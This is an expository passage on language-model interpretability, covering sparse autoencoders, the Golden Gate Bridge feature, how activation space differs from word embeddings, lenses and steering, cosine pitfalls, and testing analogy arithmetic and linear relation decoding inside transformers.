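The penalty is necessary because a list with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in many ways. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could use the first two directions with values of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8, or the third alone with a value of 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty, and it is the right one if (0.6, 0.8) is the model's direction for French.

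Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a model with one layer and 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders' features were usually easier to interpret than the neurons. Some features stopped responding to any input during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

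### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

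The best-known feature from that autoencoder, number 31,164,353, responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In Anthropic's examples, it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Anthropic reported in a separate announcement that Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge when the researchers turned the feature up, so the direction affected the model's output as well as representing its input.

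The name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only the feature's strongest responses. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responds, more weakly, to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge most of the time it is active, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to interpret, so it can't show how well the method works for a typical feature.

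### Whether the learned directions are the model's own

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still find the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct average number active.

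When all features were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One found only 3 of the 3,200. A direction counted as found if its cosine with a learned direction was above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps exactly 20 features for every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true in language, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them for the most common features.

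The test has more active features per dimension than typical uses of the method. If 20 features with a value of 1 are active in 100 dimensions, the interference with the reading of another feature is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one of the real models that Korznikov and colleagues studied, the interference would be about 0.26. This crowding doesn't explain the whole failure, since TopK recovered nearly all the equally common features from the same data.

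Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions on real models. In one restricted version, the directions started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. This version scored almost as well as the ordinary autoencoders on how easy the features were to interpret (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on changing one fact without affecting others (0.73 against 0.72).

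These results are less damaging than they sound. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that position, so it may have learned a good deal about a real feature. When the directions were completely fixed at random, the score for changing facts fell to 0.57–0.62, and in a comparison using another design, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. These scores are still high enough to support the main conclusion that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

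Researchers can also use artificial data to test sparse autoencoder benchmarks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs learned directions with known ones to maximize the total cosine, and reports the average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench's 16,384 known directions to check whether autoencoders with better benchmark scores recover the features better.

Another reason for doubt is that repeating the training can produce different features. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible. Each training run could still find some of the model's real features, but then no single run would find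 them all.

Researchers also disagree about how powerful the encoder should be. Vompa argues that standard autoencoders are limited to what dot products can read, while a transformer could use several layers to decode more tightly packed features. He proposes an encoder that corrects its estimates over several steps. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a simple encoder because they were concerned that a stronger method could recover features that the language model itself cannot read from its activations.

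## How the internal space differs from a word-embedding space

A language model computes new activation vectors for every text it processes, so researchers can collect as many as they need to train a sparse autoencoder. A word-embedding space has a fixed number of points, one for each word in its vocabulary.

### One vector per word or one per occurrence

A word embedding represents every use of a word with a single vector. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes the vector for *bank* as roughly the average of hypothetical vectors for its senses, weighted by how common each sense is. If the financial sense is (1, 0), the riverside sense is (0, 1), and 90% of uses are financial, then the vector for *bank* is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the financial sense and 0.11 with the riverside sense.

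In a transformer, each occurrence of *bank* gets its own vector once attention has added information from the words before it. In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), the vectors for many occurrences of *bank* form separate clusters for financial uses, river banks and databanks. The financial cluster divides into banks as physical places and banks as abstract institutions. The vectors for *teacher* also form three large clusters, although most people would say the word has one meaning.

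In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much context changes a word's vector in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. BERT is a transformer that also uses the text after each word, and ELMo is an older recurrent model. For words that occur in at least five different contexts, he computed the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts and subtracted the average cosine between random words in the same layer. This difference fell with depth in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer, two occurrences of the same word were hardly more alike than two random words. Words like *the* and *of* were among the most variable although they have few senses, so these models don't simply assign each word one of a few stored senses.

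Ethayarajh also reported that, in every layer, a fixed vector could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. This figure understates how well fixed vectors can do. In much of GPT-2, the share is about 30% before subtracting a baseline for random words. But even random words have an average cosine of about 0.6 there, so a single direction accounts for at least about 60% of their vectors' squared length. The 30% can therefore only describe variation around the average vector. It leaves out the average itself, which is the obvious choice for a fixed vector. In the same study, fixed vectors extracted from BERT's first layer matched people's similarity ratings better than GloVe vectors did, with a correlation of 0.315 against 0.194 on one standard test.

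The effect of context on a word's vector can peak before the final layers. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for two uses of a word differed most in the middle layers and became more alike towards the end, while the predictions for the next token differed most in the final layers. Swapping late-layer vectors between two contexts changed the predictions to match, so the vectors still contained the difference between the two uses.

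Some example sentences are badly suited to testing whether context changes a word's vector. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at *bank* in "The bank of the river was muddy" can't depend on *river*. Similarly, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" give identical vectors at *bank* in every layer, so swapping one vector for the other would change nothing. The evidence has to come from later positions or from pairs like "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear", where the difference comes before the ambiguous word.

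Other measurements found the clearest information about word senses in different layers. Liu and colleagues (2024) found it in layers 6–8 of Llama-2's 32, according to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026). In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes for the 1,000 most frequent senses got worse at intermediate depths in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and only partly recovered in later layers. So a wide angle between two uses of a word doesn't guarantee that a probe can easily identify their senses.

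### What one vector holds

A word embedding summarizes the contexts in which a word usually occurs. An activation vector contains information about the current word, its grammar, the preceding text and the likely continuation. Activation vectors are also longer. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) compares fastText (a method related to word2vec), which has 300 numbers per word, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 per token position.

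*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes on every layer of 25 models to identify a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection (past tense). In English, linear probes for the base form started with an accuracy of 0.8–1.0 and got worse with depth. In Turkish, their average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for English inflection stayed at about 0.9–1.0 in all layers.

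To check whether the probes were just memorizing words, the researchers gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The base-form probes scored barely higher than these control probes, while the inflection probes scored 0.4–0.6 higher. Early-layer vectors seem to identify the word so precisely that a probe can learn almost any labelling of words. Inflection, by contrast, is a pattern that many words share.

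In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) found a similar change with depth without choosing the properties in advance. They used independent component analysis to find directions along which the activations are distributed least like a bell curve, then measured how much text it took to activate each one. In shallow layers the token itself was often enough, but in deeper layers activating a direction took more of the preceding text. The directions included some for spelling, local grammar, stock phrases, topic and repetition over long distances.

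A single position can even hold something unrelated to the visible text. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the token *ook*, part of *crookedly*, they read *fruit* and *thinking* from the intermediate layers and *orange* from a range of layers. In the final layers, the reading changed to *edly*, the next piece of the word. A fixed vector for *ook* could not contain this information because it would be the same in every context.

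### Directions for words the model could say

The offset between two word embeddings contrasts one word with another. A direction in activation space can also represent a property of a whole passage, such as its language, or something the model may output later. The citrus experiment used directions for possible later output, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives each vocabulary token its own vector at each layer.

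The vector for a token shows how small changes to an activation affect that token's score, at the same position and at later ones, on average over 1,000 prompts. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If raising the first by 0.01 raises the score of *soccer* by 0.03 on average, and raising the second by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, the vector for *soccer* is (3, 1). Averaging over many texts separates the model's general tendency to output *soccer* from the role an activation plays in one text.

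These vectors are probes, since taking their dot products with an activation gives estimates of scores, but Gurnee and colleagues also use them to change activations. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and it was about to answer "Soccer". They measured how much of the *soccer* and *rugby* vectors the activations contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model answered "Rugby".

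They repeated this with 14 categories, using only replacements that weren't already among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement rose into the top five in 88% of cases. They then obtained a direction for each concept differently, by recording the activation before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 Jacobian-lens vectors accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept direction. When they scaled all the changes to the same size, swapping just this part brought the replacement into the top five in 59% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

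Part of this gap is built into the method, because it selects vectors for their effect on the model's words. Still, the result shows that most of a concept's direction, when computed as a difference of averages, has little to do with the model's readiness to name the concept. The same is true of activations as a whole, where combinations of up to about 25 of these vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

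The model also uses the remaining variance. When Claude had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it gave an adjective, but *adjective* didn't appear among the lens's top readings. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, *adjective* appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the property both times, but the lens could read its name only when the researchers asked about the part of speech. The lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model.

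### Where zero is

An analogy uses the differences between vectors, so it doesn't depend on where zero is. Suppose that *man* is (1, 1), *woman* is (1, −1), *king* is (3, 1) and *queen* is (3, −1). Then king − man + woman = (3, −1), which is *queen*. Adding (0, 10) to all four vectors changes the result to (3, 9), which is the new vector for *queen*. Yao and colleagues point out that the analogy holds under any such shift, because the shift cancels in every difference.

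The usual way of scoring analogies does depend on the zero point, because it picks the word with the highest cosine. In the example, the shift raises the cosine between *king* and *queen* from 0.8 to 0.998, although the analogy is just as exact as before.

A feature's value also needs a zero point. The projection of *queen* onto the feminine direction (0, −1) is 1 before the shift and −9 after it, so we can use the offset only to compare *queen* with *king*, not to determine how feminine *queen* is. Similarly, without the baseline we could tell that one text is more French than another, but not whether either contains any French. A probe can correct for a shift by adding a constant to its dot product.

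This matters when researchers delete a feature. In the earlier example of French and formality with a baseline of (1, 1), a text without French has a projection of 1.4 onto the French direction. Subtracting that projection leaves 0, which corresponds to a French value of −1.4. Adding a steering vector avoids the problem because it changes the value by the same amount wherever zero is. Yao and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues tested refusal both ways, adding a vector at its full length and separately deleting its direction, and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both methods worked, but only deletion treats a projection of 0 as the absence of refusal.

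### Later layers use the vectors

Word2vec's vectors are the end product of its training. Another program can take them as input, but the offset from *king* to *queen* has no effect by itself. A language model's activation vectors are intermediate results that later layers use in their calculations, so a change along one direction can change the model's output from "Soccer" to "Rugby".

The most prominent directions in the geometry aren't necessarily the ones the later layers use most. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) set individual coordinates to 0 in the last four layers of several transformers and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that most influenced cosine similarity weren't the ones that most influenced predictions.

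For the same reason, a test of steering should examine the model's output. Li and Subramani subtracted the average activation of past-tense forms from that of *-ing* forms, as one might calculate an offset between word embeddings, and added the difference to the activation for words like *jumped*. In most models, their probes then classified the result as an *-ing* form. This shows that adding the difference moves activations into the region the probe classifies as *-ing*, but not that the model would have written *jumping*.

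### Directions at different depths

A word-embedding space has no layers, whereas a transformer has a residual-stream vector after each layer. Yao and colleagues argue that moving a direction between two places requires an explicit map, even when the vectors in both have the same number of entries, as they do throughout the residual stream. The logit lens uses no such map, while the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a change at one layer on the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the logit lens often produces nothing readable.

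Comparing directions across layers of the residual stream is somewhat justified, because a vector stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. Also, a rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged has to apply at all layers at once, so it preserves the cosines between directions at different layers. But later layers can still use an old direction for a new purpose.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used cosine similarity to track features through Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features at each place they studied. For every feature in the residual stream after a layer, they looked for the most similar direction in the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output.

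- If only the earlier stream had a close match, the layer had probably passed the feature on.
- If a block's output also had one, that block had probably processed the feature.
- If only a block's output had one, the feature was probably new.

In layers 0–5, many features had no identifiable source. The pattern was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After layer 18, fewer new features appeared, and most features came from the preceding layer. Some features that look new may be older ones that the previous layer's autoencoder missed.

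Laptev and colleagues tested the links by removing the matching feature from the activation and checking whether the later feature disappeared. Overall, removing the closest match worked much better than removing one of the five closest at random, though which one they removed mattered little for matches in the attention and MLP outputs. Features change a lot over many layers, so they compared only neighbouring layers and chained the matches together. They couldn't use the published attention autoencoders in this way because those take vectors of 2,048 numbers, while the vectors in Gemma's residual stream have 2,304.

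### Why cosine can mislead

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles. If we put 100 in front of both, giving (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, −3), their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.998. Large values in some residual stream coordinates have a similar effect in transformers, although nothing in the design makes particular coordinates special.

Timkey and van Schijndel calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between random words. They also removed the largest contributor, recomputed the cosines, and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table gives one strongly affected layer for each of three transformers, including XLNet (2019).

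| Vectors | Average cosine of random words | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained after removing it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |

In GPT-2, removing the three largest contributors brought the last figure down to 23.2%. A ranking of words by cosine in these layers therefore depends mostly on a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found that such coordinates correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. They corrected for this by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The cosines then agreed better with people's judgments of word similarity, and the later layers no longer looked much worse than the earlier ones.

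Word embeddings have a milder form of the problem. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts a 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that trained word vectors share a large average vector and a few strong directions, which reflect word frequency more than meaning. Removing these improved the vectors' performance. The paper also compares the token embedding tables of six modern language models and finds that, by its measure, the effect in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as strong as in the next most affected model.

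Newer transformers still have very large coordinates, but their size varies a lot between models. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and no more than 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes such values as occurring in a few coordinates at a single token position and hardly changing between inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the vector at that position also keeps nearly the same direction in the layers after it first becomes large.

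*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites evidence that these values influence how a model distributes attention and that removing them can make the model worse. An uneven spread of directions doesn't necessarily harm a model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports an uneven spread in both BERT and Llama, but no consistent loss of performance on tasks that use the vectors.

A large shared part can also hide differences that affect the model's predictions. If (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, −3) are the final vectors for two texts, the 100 contributes the same amount to a given word's score in both. Leaving normalization aside, any difference between the predictions comes from the remaining parts, (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. This may be why the late-layer vectors that Scott and colleagues compared looked so similar while the predictions were so different.

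### The tables at either end of the model

The token embedding table and the unembedding are fixed lists of vectors, much like word2vec's centre and context vectors. A transformer with no layers would score a pair of tokens almost as word2vec does, except that it would predict only the next token, not neighbours on both sides.

Researchers can analyse the token embedding table without running the model on any text. Liu and Han treated its rows (50,257 in GPT-2 and 256,000 in Gemma 2 2B) as a layer without context and found directions that group related tokens. But the model's first layer uses these rows, so changing one can change the model's output. An unembedding column represents a token as a possible output, whatever the current word is. The Jacobian-lens vectors extend these output vectors to earlier layers, with one vector per token at each depth.

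Word embeddings and activations also have much in common. Both come from training that rewards predicting words from their surroundings. In both spaces, researchers add vectors, measure them with dot products, and average the differences between vectors to find directions. Inflection is easy to find in both. Its offsets were the most nearly parallel in word2vec, and linear probes can detect it at almost any depth of a transformer.

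| | Word embeddings | Token embedding table and unembedding | Activation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector for each | Word | Token in the vocabulary | Token position in a text, at each layer |
| *Bank* in two contexts | Same vector | Same vector | Usually different vectors after the first attention block |
| What a vector holds | Average usage | The token as an input or a possible output | The word, its grammar and context, and the likely continuation |
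| What a direction can stand for | A contrast between words | A contrast between tokens | Also a property of a passage, or a word the model could say |
| Zero point | Offsets don't need one | Offsets don't need one | Feature values need one |
| What uses the vectors | Researchers or a separate program | The first layer, or the final scoring step | All later layers |
| Comparison across depth | No layers to compare | One table at each end | Needs a map or a way to match features |
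| Cosine between random words | About 0.1 in the tests above | Varies widely between models | Sometimes close to 1 |

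## Testing king minus man plus woman inside a language model

Researchers have repeated the analogy test with activation vectors. The arithmetic works for some relations at some layers, usually after researchers remove information irrelevant to the relation. Other relations need a more general formula, which multiplies the vector by a matrix before adding an offset. Some fit neither formula, even though the model answers questions about them correctly.

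### Turning activations into word vectors

An activation vector belongs to a position in a text, so there is no single vector for *king* to put into the formula. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, solved this by giving all the words in a task the same short context. For capitals, they ran Llama-2-7b on "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece" and so on. They used the activation at the word's last token, after a given layer, as the word's vector. Then they computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest vector was the one for *Beijing*. They did this for every combination of two pairs in the task.

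The prefix gives context about what kind of word follows. Without one, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like *real* isn't recognizable as a currency on its own. Accuracy on the capitals of common countries was slightly better without a prefix. Any shift that the prefix adds equally to all the word vectors doesn't affect an analogy.

The raw activations gave the right word 47% of the time. After a transformation that picks out word meanings, accuracy rose to 80%. These figures seem to describe capitals, not gender, because the paper gives them beside the example of Athens and Beijing, and Feucht and colleagues' project page puts the best raw score for countries and capitals at around 50%. The transformation also helped with family words such as *uncle* and *aunt*, the task closest to *king* and *queen*.

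These scores aren't directly comparable with those for word2vec. The usual word2vec test excludes the three input words as answers, but Feucht and colleagues can't have done so, because in some tasks the wrong answers were often input words. That makes their test harder, but they also searched for the nearest vector only among the words in the same task, which makes it easier. The currency task from the word2vec test set covers 30 countries, so it has at most 60 candidates, while Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vocabulary had 189,533 words.

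### Removing what the analogy doesn't need

Suppose that activations have three numbers, the first two for a word's meaning and the third for its spelling:

- Greece = (1, 0, 2)
- Athens = (1, 1, −2)
- China = (3, 0, 1)
- Beijing = (3, 1, 3)

Then Athens − Greece + China = (3, 1, −3). The first two numbers match *Beijing*, but the nearest vector is *Athens*, about 2.2 away, while *Beijing* is 6 away. The spellings of the four words don't form an analogy, and their contribution outweighs that of the meanings. If we drop the third number from every vector, the result is (3, 1), which is exactly *Beijing*.

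In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to drop. Feucht and colleagues took the directions from the weights of induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model repeat earlier text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) had distinguished two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, and the model needs them to repeat nonsense. Concept induction heads copy the meanings of whole words, and the model relies on them for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers switched off the token heads, the model paraphrased text it would otherwise have copied word for word.

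The product OV of an attention head's value matrix (V) and its final, output matrix (O) determines what the head can copy from a vector. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

concept lens = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They multiplied every word's activation by this matrix before doing the arithmetic. They built a token lens the same way from the 80 strongest token heads. The heads come from different layers, so they never act on the same vector in the model, but the researchers added them up because this had worked in earlier research.

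Since the lens is a matrix, applying it before or after adding and subtracting vectors gives the same result. It only changes the distances between vectors, and therefore which word is nearest. The matrix comes entirely from the model's existing weights. Nobody trained it on pairs of countries and capitals, so it can't have learned the answers from the test.

With 80 heads, the lens's matrix loses no dimension completely, although the name "subspace" suggests that it keeps some directions and discards the rest. To find out how many directions the arithmetic needs, Feucht and colleagues split the matrix into 4,096 steps, as can be done with any matrix. Each step measures a vector's projection onto one direction, multiplies it by a fixed strength and outputs the result along another direction. Accuracy held up when they kept as few as the 256 strongest steps, so the arithmetic needs only a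 small part of the space.

#### Which tasks improved

The concept lens worked best for relations of meaning, and the token lens for many changes of spelling. For pairs like *code* and *coding*, the project page reports about 80% accuracy with the token lens and 30% with raw activations. Both lenses could turn singular nouns into plurals, which changes the meaning and adds an *s*. Only the token lens could turn *search* into *searches*, which has more to do with grammatical agreement than meaning.

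As a control, the researchers added up the OV matrices of all the model's attention heads. The sum did worse than the better of the two lenses on most of the 14 word2vec tasks, but not on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The choice of heads doesn't seem to matter much for those three.

On capitals, the arithmetic with the concept lens was as accurate as the model itself was when given five solved examples in its prompt. But the researchers did the arithmetic outside the model and never put the result back in to see what the model would write next, so this doesn't show that the model finds capitals by subtracting *Greece* from *Athens*.

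As with word embeddings, the score also depends on both the direction of the offset and the similarity between words. Shuffling the pairs, as Fournier and colleagues did with word2vec, would help to separate the two effects. This matters because offsets can look parallel simply because the activations for questions and answers form separate clusters. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found such clusters in plots of activations along three directions, in six models working on tasks such as antonyms and capitals.

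### Relations that no offset can express

Some of the failures follow from the geometry. Take the task of finding a word's first letter. If one offset *v* led from every word to its letter, we would have

remember + v = R and rabbit + v = R

so *remember* and *rabbit* would need the same vector. A lens could bring the two words closer together by removing everything except the first letter, but the raw activations can't satisfy both equations.

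Opposites have a different problem. The offset from *possible* to *impossible* would have to equal the offset from *impossible* to *possible*:

impossible − possible = possible − impossible

This is true only if the two words have the same vector, because adding the offset twice should give the starting word again, and only an offset of zero does that.

Feucht and colleagues give this as their reason for not expecting the arithmetic to work for opposites. The argument is sound for a relation that holds in both directions, but their example from the task is the pair *likely* and *unlikely*. If every pair in a list goes from the plain word to the negated one, negation could have a constant offset, and a low score on that list would need another explanation.

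For other tasks, the reason for failure is less clear. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some relations, such as the one between a state and its national parks, may be too complex for the model to encode directly in its activations.

### An MLP block that adds the offset

A language model may also do this kind of addition itself. Feucht and colleagues link their result to a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) of how GPT-2 Medium recalls facts such as a country's capital. Merullo and colleagues found that MLP blocks in the later layers output a vector that acts like the instruction "get the capital". Adding that vector to a residual stream that represents *Poland* makes the model output *Warsaw*.

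A block that isn't linear can still add the same vector for every country. Suppose the stream's first number identifies the country, its second is 1 if the text is a request for a capital and 0 otherwise, and its third is 0 for countries and 1 for capitals. Let one neuron have the input vector (0, 1, 0) and the output vector (0, 0, 1). For a request for Poland's capital, the stream might be (2, 1, 0). Its dot product with the input vector is 1, so the neuron adds (0, 0, 1) and the stream becomes (2, 1, 1). For China, (5, 1, 0) becomes (5, 1, 1). If the text isn't a request for a capital, the neuron adds nothing. The offset is the same for every country because the input vector's first number is 0.

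The GPT-2 Medium finding reflects the model's behaviour more closely than the nearest-word test does, because it concerns a vector that the model computes and that changes its output. But it covers only the step at which the residual stream already represents the right country. Earlier layers first have to bring that information to the position where the model will answer.

Feucht and colleagues speculate that this vector may be the same as Athens − Greece after the concept lens, since both appear in the middle to late layers. The two studies used different models, so we can't tell from their results whether the vectors are the same. Computing both vectors in one model and comparing their directions would test this.

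### A matrix plus an offset

A more general formula for a relation is

answer's vector ≈ W × subject's vector + b

where *W* is a matrix and *b* is a constant vector. In word2vec arithmetic, *W* leaves the vector unchanged and *b* is an offset such as woman − man.

A matrix can map a word to its opposite. If *possible* is (3, 1) and *impossible* is (3, −1), a matrix that reverses the sign of the second number turns each into the other. A matrix can also map a word to its first letter. If the first number stands for the letter R, and *remember* is (1, 2) and *rabbit* is (1, 5), a matrix that sets the second number to 0 turns both into (1, 0), the vector for R.

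*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this formula can replace part of a model's computation. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject's vector is the activation at an intermediate layer for the last token of the name. The answer's vector is the activation at *the* after the last layer, from which the model predicts *trumpet*. Many non-linear layers lie between the two.

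Hernandez and colleagues obtained the matrix from the slope of that computation. The function x², for example, has the value 9 and the slope 6 at x = 3, so near 3 it is about 9 + 6(x − 3), or 6x − 9. For vectors, the slope is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. The researchers calculated this matrix for eight subjects, such as eight musicians, and averaged the results to get *W* and *b*.

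The slopes were too shallow. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the formula gave the same next token as the model in 43% of cases on average. Agreement rose to 59% when the researchers multiplied *W* by 2.25. It was 17% when they multiplied *W* by 0, leaving only the constant *b*.

#### Which relations fit

The tests used 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. The relations covered world knowledge, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with a job. Hernandez and colleagues used only facts the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer for most subjects.

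The table gives results for four relations in GPT-J. It shows a range where the score varied with the wording of the prompt. The last column shows how often an edit based on the formula changed the model's answer to a chosen alternative.

| Relation | Same answer as the model | Successful edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adjective and superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Country and capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
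| Athlete and sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person and occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

For companies and their CEOs, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name dozens of CEOs correctly. The linear methods tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

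They also tried an offset without a matrix. They averaged the difference between the answer's vector and the subject's vector over eight examples and added it to the vector for a new subject. For all four types of relation, this matched the model less often than the full formula did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to word-style arithmetic, because this offset must cover the change from an intermediate layer to the last one as well as the change from subject to answer, whereas Feucht and colleagues compared words at the same layer.

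The formula also did much worse when the subject's vector came from the token embedding table. The early layers must therefore add information to the name's vector before the answer becomes easy to read from it. For example, the fixed vector for *Davis* presumably doesn't contain Miles Davis's instrument.

#### Using the formula to change an answer

Hernandez and colleagues wanted the model to write that Miles Davis plays the guitar, so they subtracted the answer vector for Miles Davis from the answer vector for Cat Stevens, a guitarist. They then worked backwards through *W* to find a change in the subject's vector that would produce this difference, and added that change to the activation for Miles Davis. The model continued, "guitar live with his band."

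If *W* multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, reversing it multiplies any error along the second direction by 100. The researchers therefore used only the directions that *W* multiplies by relatively large factors.

Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and for almost every relation they succeeded more often than the formula matched the model's answer. This makes sense because an edit only has to move the activation far enough to make the new answer the most likely one. Across layers, the edits worked about as well as replacing the subject's whole vector with the other subject's. The formula therefore describes directions that the model uses, at least for the relations where it fits.

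#### Where in the model the formula works

In GPT-J, the formula for athletes and their sports worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then its accuracy fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers replace facts about the athlete with information for predicting the next word. To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so the sport came directly after the athlete's name. The accuracy then kept improving in the later layers.

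The subject's vector can also contain an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. The model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time. When they applied the formula to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

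### How often the words occur together

The relations that fit tend to be those whose words often occur together in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations from the same collection in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training data. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject and its answer occurred in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens.

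In OLMo, the success rate of edits for a relation correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subject and answer occurred together. The correlation was only 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. So it seems to matter that *France* and *Paris* occur together, not just that both words are common.

Edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once a relation's count passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues tested versions of the OLMo models saved at eight points in training. Even after 41 billion tokens, relations that had already passed the threshold were very likely to have a good linear formula. Larger models may need fewer examples, but the researchers caution that three models are too few to tell.

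A model can also give correct answers without representing the facts this way. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt contained examples, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model must produce most of these answers some other way, or through a linear map that this method doesn't find.

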